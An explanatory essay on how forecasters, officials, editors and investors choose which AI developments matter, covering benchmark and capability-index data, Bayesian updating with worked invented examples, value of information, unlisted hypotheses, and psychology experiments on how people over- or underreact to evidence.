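# How analysts decide which AI developments matter

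## The problem of choosing among too many developments

Many people now follow artificial intelligence (AI) for a living. They read research papers, test results, company announcements and reports from workplaces to try to judge how fast the technology is advancing and what effects it will have. No person or team can read all this material, so every analyst works from a small selection, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they chose it.

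These analysts work in several occupations. Forecasters estimate the probability or date of an event, such as AI systems becoming able to do most office work, and must decide whether a new result should change their estimate. Government officials and think-tank staff decide which developments to bring before a minister or legislature, and when, since a premature warning damages their credibility and a late one may be useless. Newsletter writers and editors have limited space and few reporters. Some work with fixed lists, such as the one *MIT Technology Review* keeps for AI alone, separate from its yearly list of breakthrough technologies. Investors have to judge whether a development changes a company's value, preferably before other investors do.

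Different readers draw on much the same material about AI. United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* lists researchers, policymakers, journalists and the general public as the readers of the AI Index, an annual publication of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The same item can be important to one of these readers and worthless to another.

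### How much there is to read

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI papers in computer science for 2024, the latest year in its series, up from 102,000 in 2013. The count covers English-language work in one bibliographic database, and software classified which papers were about AI. Growth slowed to 6.3% in 2024, when AI accounted for about 41% of computer science publications in the database.

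More recent figures exist for preprints, the papers that researchers post online before a journal has reviewed them. According to *Article statistics for 2025*, a tally by the preprint server arXiv, authors posted 136,823 computer science papers there in 2025, or about 375 a day. Not all of them concern AI. Still, an analyst who gave each one a single minute would need more than six hours a day, weekends included. The total for January 2025 was 8,432; *Article statistics for 2022* gives 4,635 for January 2022. (The preprints partly overlap with Stanford's count, so the two totals do not add up to a larger one.)

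Experts single out far fewer AI systems. Stanford HAI reports 95 notable models for 2025, about one every four days, after 98 in 2024 and 119 in 2023. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its staff pick models by hand, choosing those that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or gathered many citations. They still add older models, so the totals for past years may change. An analyst who starts from this list has a manageable number of systems to examine but relies on Epoch for part of the selection.

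Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 listed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Analysts therefore have the least information about some of the models they most want to understand.

Simple filters reduce the number of developments to review, but they cannot fix gaps in the data. Stanford HAI counted about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only 206,880 had ten or more stars, which users give to show interest in a project, so requiring ten stars removes over 96% of the total. Most of the removed projects are personal or experimental work that hardly anybody looked at. But the data exclude projects on Gitee and GitCode, which Chinese developers often use instead of GitHub, and lowering the threshold would not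 add them.

### The basic measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets analysts compare AI systems with one another and over time. The tasks may be mathematics problems, programming jobs or exam questions.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Scores then stay flat however much the systems improve, so someone who watched only that benchmark would conclude that progress had stopped.

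A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so the score depends less on any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than 50 benchmarks, and Epoch AI requires results from at least four of them before it scores a model. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores on the index. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores about 129, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

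The index also shows how often the leading model changes. Epoch AI found that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models took the lead, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days.

Some of these changes are too small to rely on. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change at the top, even when the difference falls within the confidence interval, the range in which the true value plausibly lies. GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, scored 155.85 against 154.72 for GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the interval around each score was nine or ten points wide. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would last moderately longer. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news article on the Epoch figures,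 gives two readings of them, that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match and that competition has since become much fiercer. An analyst cannot tell from the length of the leads whether progress has sped up, because a short lead may only mean that several companies are close together.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may need only minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the time-horizon series that other analysts cite most often.

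A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. How well analysts can make one depends heavily on whether that level can be measured. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Most timelines concern something much vaguer, such as human-level machine intelligence, for which no comparable rating existed as of 2020.

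AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop new ones. It ranges from writing code for human researchers to choosing and running experiments without them. Forecasters give it special attention because better systems could speed up the research that produces still better ones.

### Three senses in which a development matters

People who call a development important may mean any of three things, and an analyst who does not keep them apart will select badly.

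A development may change a forecast without involving any new system or event. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an essay in which the researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho examine predictions that automated AI research will soon bring nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft. They argue that such predictions often rest only on AI models becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the technologies are to build. A forecaster who accepts this argument should expect some of these technologies later.

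News of a development may also change a decision, but only if it makes one option better than another. A forecast can change a lot without changing the decision. Experts surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues ranked how to make forecasts guide action among the highest priorities for research on AI forecasting. The sample was small (15 of 32 invitees took part, and 12 completed the final ratings), but it included people from government, industry, universities and nonprofits.

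Finally, a development may change the world directly, whether or not anyone has forecast it or has a decision to make about it. Stanford HAI gives an estimate of 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Training the model produced these emissions even though it did not raise the top score on Epoch's index, where it scored 147.1, the same as OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier.

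The release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026 shows how the three senses can differ in a single case. OpenAI's new model scored 161.3 on Epoch AI's index, up from 157.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven weeks earlier. Epoch AI had estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. At 15 points a year, the expected gain over seven weeks is about two points. The actual gain was 3.4, with an interval for the new score of 158.4 to 170.3. A forecaster who already expected the trend to continue had almost nothing to revise, while one who had expected a plateau had more.

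The same release gave a company that buys whichever model is strongest a reason to switch suppliers or subscriptions that week. Its effect on the world depended on what people then did with the model, which an index score doesn't measure. So an editor could defend putting the release on the front page, and a forecaster could defend ignoring it, while agreeing on the facts.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

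Analysts of AI took the language of signals and noise largely from the study of military surprise. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a government that had so many warnings. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and most of the time Washington predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. Wohlstetter reconstructed the information officials had before the attack and found that it was divided among several agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some reports, and secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them. Officials missed still others among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia.

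In her account, much of the material that competed with the warnings was evidence for other attacks Japan might plausibly have made, whereas the usual summary treats it as irrelevant. The warnings look clear today because everyone knows which attack came. For AI, a signal is an observation that should change an analyst's forecast, and noise is news that would have appeared about equally often whichever forecast were true. The same report can be either, depending on the question, as a report about Siberia was noise to someone wondering about Hawaii but a signal to someone wondering about the Soviet Union.

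The foreword to the book attributes the danger to a "poverty of expectations" rather than to clumsy reading of the evidence. It describes this poverty as "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". If that is right, more skill in interpreting reports would not have been enough, because officials also needed to consider a wider range of possible events.

Analysts later used the book to interpret the Cuban Missile Crisis and the terrorist attacks of 2001, according to *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), a profile by RAND, the research organisation where she worked. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a formal study that returns to Pearl Harbor, adds a distinction her readers can easily miss, between estimating the probability of an attack and deciding when to report it. In its model, an analyst observes signals and updates the probability, then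 chooses whether to alert a superior now or wait for more information. Two analysts who estimate the same probability may choose differently if a false alarm would harm one of them more.

The second borrowed term, the weak signal, comes from business strategy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Read and Respond to Weak Digital Signals* credits it to an article by the management scholar Igor Ansoff and applies it to early signs of where and how change is emerging. Ansoff's *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975) starts from the Arab oil embargo. Crises had been catching large companies unprepared since the 1950s, and commentators had blamed a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems. But most of the companies that the oil crisis caught unprepared already had such systems.

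Better procedures alone may not solve this problem. Ansoff's remedy was partly about timing. *Strategic issue management* (Ansoff, 1980) compares periodic planning with two systems that respond to signals as they arrive, one for strong signals and one for weak ones, and proposes criteria for choosing among the three. Weak signals are difficult to act on because most odd observations lead nowhere, and an analyst who acted on all of them would be wrong nearly every time.

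### Selecting, weighting and revising

The work of an analyst divides into three tasks, which go wrong in different ways.

Mistakes in selecting what to examine are hard to notice, because analysts seldom find out what was in a paper they never opened. The remedies are mostly organisational: lists of things to watch, a division of labour, sorting software, and other people's newsletters.

Weighting means deciding how much an item, once examined, should change one's view. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the news would be under two rival forecasts. An organisation can select items well and still weight them badly. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023), in *Building Hyper-Awareness*, report that many organisations scan for weak signals but most of them dismiss what they find as anomalies.

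Revising means changing the framework, the set of ideas about what drives AI progress that an analyst returns to when deciding what to watch and how to interpret it. Suppose an analyst follows a saturated benchmark. Each month the analyst looks up the new scores, sees that they have hardly moved, and leaves the forecast alone. Each judgement is sound given the choice of benchmark, but the forecast still drifts further from the truth until the analyst changes the benchmark.

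## When a piece of news should change a forecast

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a news item should move a forecast, if they can estimate how probable the item was under each forecast they are comparing. The rule works well for weighting news but helps less with revising a framework, because it compares only the hypotheses that the analyst has already thought of.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

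The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby, contributors to the online forum LessWrong, give the rule in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the news, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. "Likelihood" here means how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, not how likely the hypothesis is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the term unfortunate but now unavoidable.

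Suppose an analyst gives a 20% probability to fast progress, in which AI keeps improving at its recent pace for the next five years, and 80% to slow progress, in which that pace soon halves. (All numbers here are invented.) A new model then sets a record on a well-known benchmark. Even slow progress produces records, so the analyst puts the probability of such a record at 0.9 if progress is fast and 0.6 if it is slow. The record is 1.5 times as likely under fast progress, so the analyst multiplies the odds of fast progress by 1.5, raising them from 0.25 to 0.375. Dividing 0.375 by 1.375 converts those odds to a probability of about 27%.

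Now suppose the news is instead that an AI system has completed a month-long engineering project without human help. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.5 if progress is fast and 0.05 if it is slow. The ratio of these probabilities is 10, so the odds of fast progress rise from 0.25 to 2.5, and its probability rises from 20% to 71%.

Even if progress is fast, the project was less likely than the benchmark record, but it changes the forecast more because it would have been very surprising if progress were slow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The smaller of the project's two probabilities, the one under the slow hypothesis, therefore needs the most careful estimate. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the probability of the fast hypothesis would reach only 38%.

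Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* takes logarithms of both sides of the equation, so that successive pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying and their strengths are easier to compare. On this scale, the project counts for as much as five or six benchmark records, provided the records are independent.

### Expected news

A forecast is inconsistent if the forecaster expects future news to raise it on average. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that, under probability theory, a large chance of weak evidence in one direction must be offset by a small chance of strong evidence in the other.

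In the benchmark example, the overall probability of a record is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.66. A record would raise the probability of the fast hypothesis to 27%, and the lack of one would lower it to 6%. The average of the two, weighted by 0.66 and 0.34, is 20%, the analyst's starting estimate. A derivation on LessWrong shows that this average always matches the prior probability, by splitting the prior into the cases where the observation occurs and those where it does not. So the analyst can think a small rise is more likely than not and still expect no change on average.

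The absence of an expected development is therefore evidence too. If the period ends and no AI system has completed a month-long project, the probability of the fast hypothesis should fall from 20% to 12%.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses people who become much more worried about AI each time a company releases a better model, such as GPT-4. He thinks this can make sense if they did not expect AI to improve so much so soon, or if they received other unexpected evidence, such as concerned experts quitting their jobs. But people who are sure the next release will worry them more already have a reason to be more worried today.

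Some reasoning violates the principle. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* retells the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld's 1631 account of witch trials, in which an evil life counted as proof of guilt and so did a good one, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. An analyst makes the same mistake by taking new records as a sign of fast progress and a lack of records as a sign that companies are hiding their best models. Companies may well hide models, but new records and a lack of them cannot both raise the same forecast.

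### Repeated and selective reports

When an analyst applies Bayes' rule to several items in turn, the probability of each new item must take into account the items already counted. Suppose two newspapers report the month-long project using the same company dataset. The first report raises the fast hypothesis to 71%. An analyst who treated the second as fresh evidence would multiply the odds by 10 again and reach 96%. But once the first report was out, the second was about equally probable whether progress is fast or slow. Its ratio is therefore close to 1, and the forecast should stay at 71%.

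A second source is useful if the analyst doubted the first. If independent reviewers inspected a project credited to an AI and found that people had secretly helped, the forecast would change a great deal, so it is worth having them check the first report.

Overlap between pieces of evidence is often partial and harder to see. A record on one benchmark and the resulting rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index are partly the same evidence. Results on two programming tests also overlap, since a model that does well on one usually does well on the other. The analyst has to estimate how probable the second result was under each hypothesis, given the first. If that probability is 0.95 under the fast hypothesis and 0.85 under the slow one, the second result has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, even if it would have had a ratio of 1.5 on its own.

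Selective publication changes the likelihood ratio, because the analyst sees only what a company chose to announce. Suppose the probability of a record on any single benchmark is 0.3 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. If an outside group picks one benchmark beforehand and finds a record, the likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the probability of fast progress from 20% to 43%.

A company that runs ten benchmarks and announces only its best result provides much weaker evidence than one that sets a record on the only benchmark it runs. If the ten results are independent, the probability of at least one record is 0.97 under the fast hypothesis and 0.65 under the slow one. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the forecast rises only to 27%. If the company then discloses that the other nine tests produced no record, the ratio becomes 0.31 and the forecast falls to 7%, because ten tests should produce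 about three records if progress is fast and about one if it is slow. An analyst who reads the announcement needs to know, or at least estimate, how many tests the company ran.

### What information is worth

A correct update to a forecast may still have no practical use. The value of information is how much better the best decision is expected to turn out with the information than without it. If someone would make the same decision whatever the information turned out to be, its value is zero.

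Suppose a ministry is considering a retraining programme that costs €10 million and will save €100 million if AI progress is fast and nothing if it is slow. The programme is worth funding if the probability of fast progress is above 10%, so a ministry that puts it at 20% would fund the programme. Finding out whether an AI system can complete the month-long project would move that probability to 71% if it can and 12% if it can't. The ministry would fund the programme in both cases, so the information has no value for this decision.

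The benchmark result is worth more to this ministry, although a record has a much smaller likelihood ratio. If no record appears, the fast hypothesis falls to 6% and the ministry can drop the programme. The gain from dropping it, multiplied by the probability that no record appears, makes the information worth €1.4 million. If the programme cost €50 million and its savings were unchanged, the project would be worth more, because only the project could lift the forecast above the required 50%.

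| Observation | Fast hypothesis if it occurs | Fast hypothesis if it does not | Value for a €10 million programme | Value for a €50 million programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark record | 27% | 6% | €1.4 million | nothing |
| Month-long project | 71% | 12% | nothing | €3 million |

These values are the most the ministry should give up for the information, whether in money, staff time or delay. They also show why an analyst who ranks news by likelihood ratio alone may serve a decision maker badly.

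### Hypotheses that nobody listed

So far the analyst has had only two hypotheses, and one of them was assumed to be right. *The "catch-all" factor* (2015) reprints a 1962 discussion in which the statistician G.A. Barnard challenged this kind of assumption with Leonard Savage, an advocate of Bayesian statistics. Barnard argued that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses contains every possibility, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data. A hypothesis missing from the list in effect has a probability of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise.

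*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the problem with a food inspector who suspects a restaurant of poor hygiene. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in three thousand if it is careless. If she began with equal priors, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one.

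But five positives were also very improbable if the kitchen was careless. The inspector then thinks of a third explanation, that her test strips were contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. If she gives this explanation the same prior as the others, it is more than three thousand times as probable as the careless kitchen, even though she has not tested another dish. For an AI analyst, the equivalent of contaminated strips might be a benchmark whose answers were in a model's training data.

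One remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of these". Suppose the AI analyst reserves 10% and splits the rest in the same proportion as before, with 18% for the fast hypothesis and 72% for the slow one. A small laboratory then builds a model that matches the best ones with a hundredth of their computing power. Under both hypotheses, better models need more computing power, so this event had a probability of only 0.02 under each. The analyst guesses that its probability was 0.2 if neither hypothesis is right. That is 10 times as high, so the odds that neither is right rise from 0.1/0.9 to 1.11, a probability of 53%. The fast hypothesis falls to 9% and the slow one to 38%.

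Without the reserve, the analyst would have treated the event as noise and left the forecast unchanged, because the event was equally probable under both listed hypotheses.

The obvious objection is that the 0.2 has no principled basis. A hypothesis with specific content implies how probable various events are, but "none of these" has no such content. The result also depends on the number chosen. With 0.5 the reserve would rise to 74% and with 0.05 to 22%, but with 0.01 it would shrink to 5%.

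The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a reserve of this kind in 1970, which he called the catch-all hypothesis, and suggested giving it no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree, and they also leave its likelihood undefined. This answers the objection, but the analyst can no longer calculate the 53%, or any other absolute probability. The analyst can still compare the listed hypotheses with each other. *bayes rule odds form*, another online tutorial, illustrates this with a murder mystery in which the relative odds of three suspects remain correct however one divides the remaining 8% among everybody else.

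On this approach, the original 20% forecast for fast progress becomes conditional on either the fast or the slow hypothesis being right. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this. Their analyst works with the listed hypotheses until the evidence prompts a new one, then gives the new hypothesis a prior as if it had been there from the start and recalculates with the old evidence. They offer no rule for when to look for a new hypothesis, but they note that the evidence was typically very improbable under every listed one. Low probability alone cannot be enough, since a benchmark score of exactly 61.37% is improbable under almost any hypothesis. A result that the listed hypotheses made more probable must also have seemed possible at the outset.

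Economists have reached a related rule by studying choices. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) model a decision maker who becomes aware of new possibilities but keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones the same. If the AI analyst began with 20% and 80% and gives a newly conceived hypothesis 25%, the others fall to 15% and 60%, still one to four. The rule does not determine how much probability the new hypothesis gets. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the model so that a discovery can also rule out states the decision maker had thought possible.

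Philosophers disagree about whether the old proportions should always stay fixed. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that a general version of the rule fails and that no plausible restriction would save it. The rule can also seem doubtful in forecasting, since an analyst who learns of AI research automation for the first time might reasonably raise the fast hypothesis relative to the slow one. By contrast, de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism and its catch-all propositions, and treats growing awareness as a growing ability to draw distinctions. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, holds that philosophers still have no satisfactory account.

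The 53% is therefore better used as a reason to look for a third hypothesis than as a forecast. The analyst has this reason whenever they think the event's probability under some unlisted hypothesis was higher than the 0.02 it had under the listed ones, and the guess affects only how strong the reason is.

### Anomalies and revised frameworks

An analyst can use an odd observation in a calculation only after noticing that it is odd. Kuhn (1962), in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argues that discovery begins when scientists notice an anomaly, something that violates the expectations of their paradigm. A paradigm is the shared framework that gives a science its problems and methods.

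A standard test can hide an anomaly. In the 1770s the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both applied the usual test for the goodness of air to the gas we now call oxygen. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Ordinary air left about one volume, and experience suggested that any other gas would leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men identified it as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. An analyst who relies on one fixed benchmark runs a similar risk, because the benchmark may not distinguish between systems that differ in ways its designers didn't consider.

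Research would be impossible without standard tests, and Kuhn did not conclude that scientists should give them up. A more modest precaution is to record the raw observation. As Wenmackers and Romeijn point out, the inspector changed "five dishes are infected" to "five dishes appear to be infected" once she doubted her test strips, although the positive results had not changed.

Someone who notices an anomaly still has to decide what to do about it. In *The Response to Crisis*, a later chapter of the same book, Kuhn says that scientists who examined every anomaly would seldom get significant work done, and he doubts that any general rule can pick out the ones that deserve attention. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory predicted only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the earth. Some people proposed changing the law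 of gravity, but in 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that only the mathematics had been wrong. Astronomers were just as patient about a discrepancy in Mercury's motion, but that discrepancy disappeared only when general relativity replaced Newton's theory.

Kuhn names some circumstances that make an anomaly more pressing. It may contradict a fundamental assumption of the paradigm or block an important practical application, as errors in astronomy blocked the design of calendars. It may also have resisted solution for a long time. Even then, he argues, scientists do not abandon a paradigm until they have another to replace it.

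The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this account made the choice between paradigms a matter of psychology, and he looked for a rational test. Scientists usually respond to a failed prediction by modifying the theory, so he applied the test to a series of theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes such a series as having a hard core of central claims, which its supporters protect, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust. A forecaster's hard core might be that more computing power produces more capable AI, with auxiliary assumptions about the price of chips.

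Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls a series of theories progressive if each new version predicts facts that nobody expected and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Applying an old generalisation to one more case does not count, such as predicting another white swan from the belief that all swans are white. The standard example of success is Edmond Halley's use of Newtonian mechanics to predict the return of a comet decades ahead. The comet's return at that time and place was highly probable under Newton's theory and very improbable under its rivals, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was very large. An assumption added afterwards to fit a known result does not support the theory in this way, because it was chosen to make the result probable.

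Forecasters can apply the test to their own frameworks, including the models behind their AI timelines. Suppose an analyst who expected slow progress sees benchmark scores rise quickly and explains that benchmarks do not reflect real work. The explanation may be correct, but it improves the framework only if it leads to new, testable predictions. For example, the analyst might predict that firms using the new models will show no gain in output over the next two years, while rivals predict a large gain. If the analyst only repeats the explanation after every new record, the framework is degenerating. The same is true if someone who expected rapid economic change blames each missed date on slow diffusion.

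The test can take a long time, and Lakatos accepted that a degenerating series may recover. A forecaster usually has to publish a number before the result is clear. There may also be no better framework. Lakatos wrote that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", and Kuhn that rejecting a paradigm without a substitute amounts to rejecting science itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Lakatos thought people must always keep a failing programme, since he seemed willing to give up Marxism even without a progressive rival. Forecasters can likewise shift most of their probability to "none of these" and publish a wider range of dates while they look for a better framework.

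## Experiments on how people weigh evidence

Psychologists and economists judge how well people weigh evidence by comparing their estimates with those given by Bayes' rule. People overreact when they move an estimate further than the rule prescribes and underreact when they don't move it far enough. For decades the experiments seemed to conflict, with some finding that people were too slow to change their minds and others that they drew strong conclusions from a few cases. Later studies produced both errors in a single experiment by varying the quality of the evidence.

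### Striking evidence and plentiful evidence

The psychologists Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). In *Decision Under Conflict*, a report on the same research, Tversky (1990) gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where the strength is the warmth of the praise and the weight is the credibility of the writer.

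*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) illustrates the difference with a coin that has one of two biases, 70% heads or 70% tails. Only the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails helps to determine which bias the coin has. If both biases were equally likely at the start, four heads in five flips, a gap of three, make the heads bias 93% probable, while 32 heads in 60 flips, a gap of four, make it 97% probable. Yet 32 heads in 60 look close to even, and people find the shorter series more convincing.

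In the experiments that Tversky summarises, participants overestimated the probability of a hypothesis when the proportion was extreme and the sample small, and underestimated it when the proportion was moderate and the sample large. This explains why the earlier findings conflicted. The psychologist Ward Edwards had shown people large samples of moderate strength and found that they underreacted. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had asked researchers whether a fairly strong result from a small sample would hold up if the study were repeated, and found that they were overconfident.

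In another study, participants predicted their own moves and those of a person they had met briefly in a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. They were much too confident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves. This fits the theory, since people have far more evidence about themselves, but it is weaker support than the sampling experiments because predicting oneself differs from predicting a stranger in other ways too. In *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) tested the distinction between strength and weight in laboratory markets and found that both affected traders' confidence, their trades and the resulting prices.

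A spectacular AI demonstration from a single run has high strength and low weight. A two-point gain averaged over thousands of tasks is the reverse, and based on these results, an analyst will probably underrate it.

### Detecting a change of regime

Massey and Wu studied a problem closer to the analyst's, which is to judge whether an unusual observation means that conditions have changed. Their experiment used two urns on a computer screen. The red urn held mostly red balls and the blue urn mostly blue ones. Each trial went as follows:

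1. The computer started with the red urn.
2. Before every draw, including the first, it might switch to the blue urn, with a fixed probability between 2% and 20%. After a switch it never went back.
3. It drew a ball and showed the colour.
4. The participant stated the probability that the switch had already happened.
5. The computer repeated steps 2 to 4 until it had drawn ten balls, then revealed whether and when it had switched.

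Throughout, the screen showed the mix of balls in both urns and the probability of a switch, so participants had all the information they needed to work out the correct answer. Across trials, the experimenters varied the probability of a switch (how stable the environment was) and how much the urns differed (how precise the signals were). The urns held 60% and 40% red balls in the noisiest condition, and 90% and 10% in the most precise one.

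These two settings matter a great deal. If the very first ball is blue, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that the switch has happened:

| | Noisy signals (60/40) | Precise signals (90/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable (2% chance of a switch) | 3% | 16% |
| Unstable (20% chance of a switch) | 27% | 69% |

Massey and Wu predicted that people would react mainly to the ball and too little to the settings, an error they call system neglect. They expected relatively more overreaction when the environment is stable and the signals are noisy, and relatively more underreaction when the environment is unstable and the signals are precise.

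The first study had 40 participants at the University of Chicago, most of whom had taken several mathematics or statistics courses. After a blue ball, the correct revision was typically 23 percentage points in the most unstable and precise condition and 6 points in the most stable and noisy one. Participants moved 12 and 2 points. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, so the prediction held only in a relative sense: the shortfall in points was largest where the theory predicted. As a share of the correct revision, though, the shortfall was larger in the stable condition, where participants made about two fifths of the revision, than in the unstable one, where they made half. The better evidence comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted to all the judgements to estimate participants' sensitivity to each setting. All nine comparisons between conditions had the predicted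 order.

The second study was a cleaner test. The researchers chose sequences of six balls so that the correct final answer averaged about 50% in every combination of settings. A perfect judge's average answer would therefore have been about the same in each combination. The 32 students instead tended to give answers that were too high in stable, noisy environments and too low in unstable, precise ones, and 29 of them showed this pattern in most comparisons. Random error could not explain the pattern, because it should have affected all the combinations alike.

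In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. In the most stable and noisy condition, they first bet on blue when the probability of a switch was only 11% on average. In the most unstable and precise condition, they waited until it was 90%. Overall, they overreacted, changing their predictions 42% more often than a perfect judge would have, whereas the first group had underreacted.

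Massey and Wu suspect the form of the answer made the difference. People who state a probability may start from their last number and adjust it too little, but a choice between red and blue allows no small adjustments. If so, an editor who must either run a story or drop it may be more likely to overreact than a forecaster who revises a percentage.

The experimenters set both the stability and the precision, so these effects are causal. In the first study, the neglect lessened a little with practice after the first few trials, but it persisted to the end.

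### Weak signals and strong signals

Most experiments on belief revision have found that people underreact to new evidence, but the experiments may have tested the wrong range of signal strengths. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, cite a survey of more than 500 experimental conditions in 21 papers. None of those conditions used a signal that was correct less than 60% of the time, and much everyday news is weaker than that.

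Their own experiment included such signals. A computer picked one of two decks of cards, green or purple, with equal probability. In the simplest version, the two decks' shares of diamonds added up to 100%, for example 55% in the green deck and 45% in the purple. Participants knew both shares, saw one card from the chosen deck and stated the probability of each deck. In this example, a diamond makes the green deck 55% probable. The researchers used 16 signal strengths, from just above 50% to about 95%, and analysed the answers of the 500 online participants who passed an attention check.

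Participants overreacted to cards that justified a probability below 60% and underreacted to cards that justified one above about 67%. The estimated switch from overreaction to underreaction came at 64%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Participants treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong, but the resulting errors were small in percentage points. On the researchers' fitted curve, a card that should bring the probability to 55% brings it to about 56.5%, while one that should bring it to 90% brings it only to 83%. A reluctance to answer "50%" does not explain the result, since 69 of the 72 people who saw a completely uninformative card gave that answer.

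The invented example of the benchmark record and the month-long engineering project falls on both sides of the crossover. The record had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which people would treat as about 1.56. The project had a ratio of 10, which they would treat as about 5.3. An analyst who began at 20% and made this error would stop at 57% after the project instead of going to 71%. (The experiment always began at 50%, so this assumes that the curve also holds for other starting points.)

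Augenblick and colleagues attribute both errors to people having only a rough sense of how informative a signal is, which leads them to treat every signal as closer to a typical one. Participants with lower scores on a short reasoning test made larger errors in both directions, as did those whose answers were more erratic. These comparisons between people are correlations, unlike the effect of signal strength, which the experimenters controlled. Over twelve rounds, the overreaction to weak signals shrank noticeably and the underreaction to strong ones shrank a little.

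The errors also affected what information people bought. In another part of the experiment, participants could pay for up to three cards before seeing any. When a single card would justify a probability of only 52.5% or 55%, it was worth less than its price, but most people still bought at least one. When a card would justify 73%, buying three was the best choice, but 81% of people bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the wasted spending, but it cannot explain why people bought too few of the more informative cards. Analysts face a similar choice when they decide how much to read, except that they spend time instead of money.

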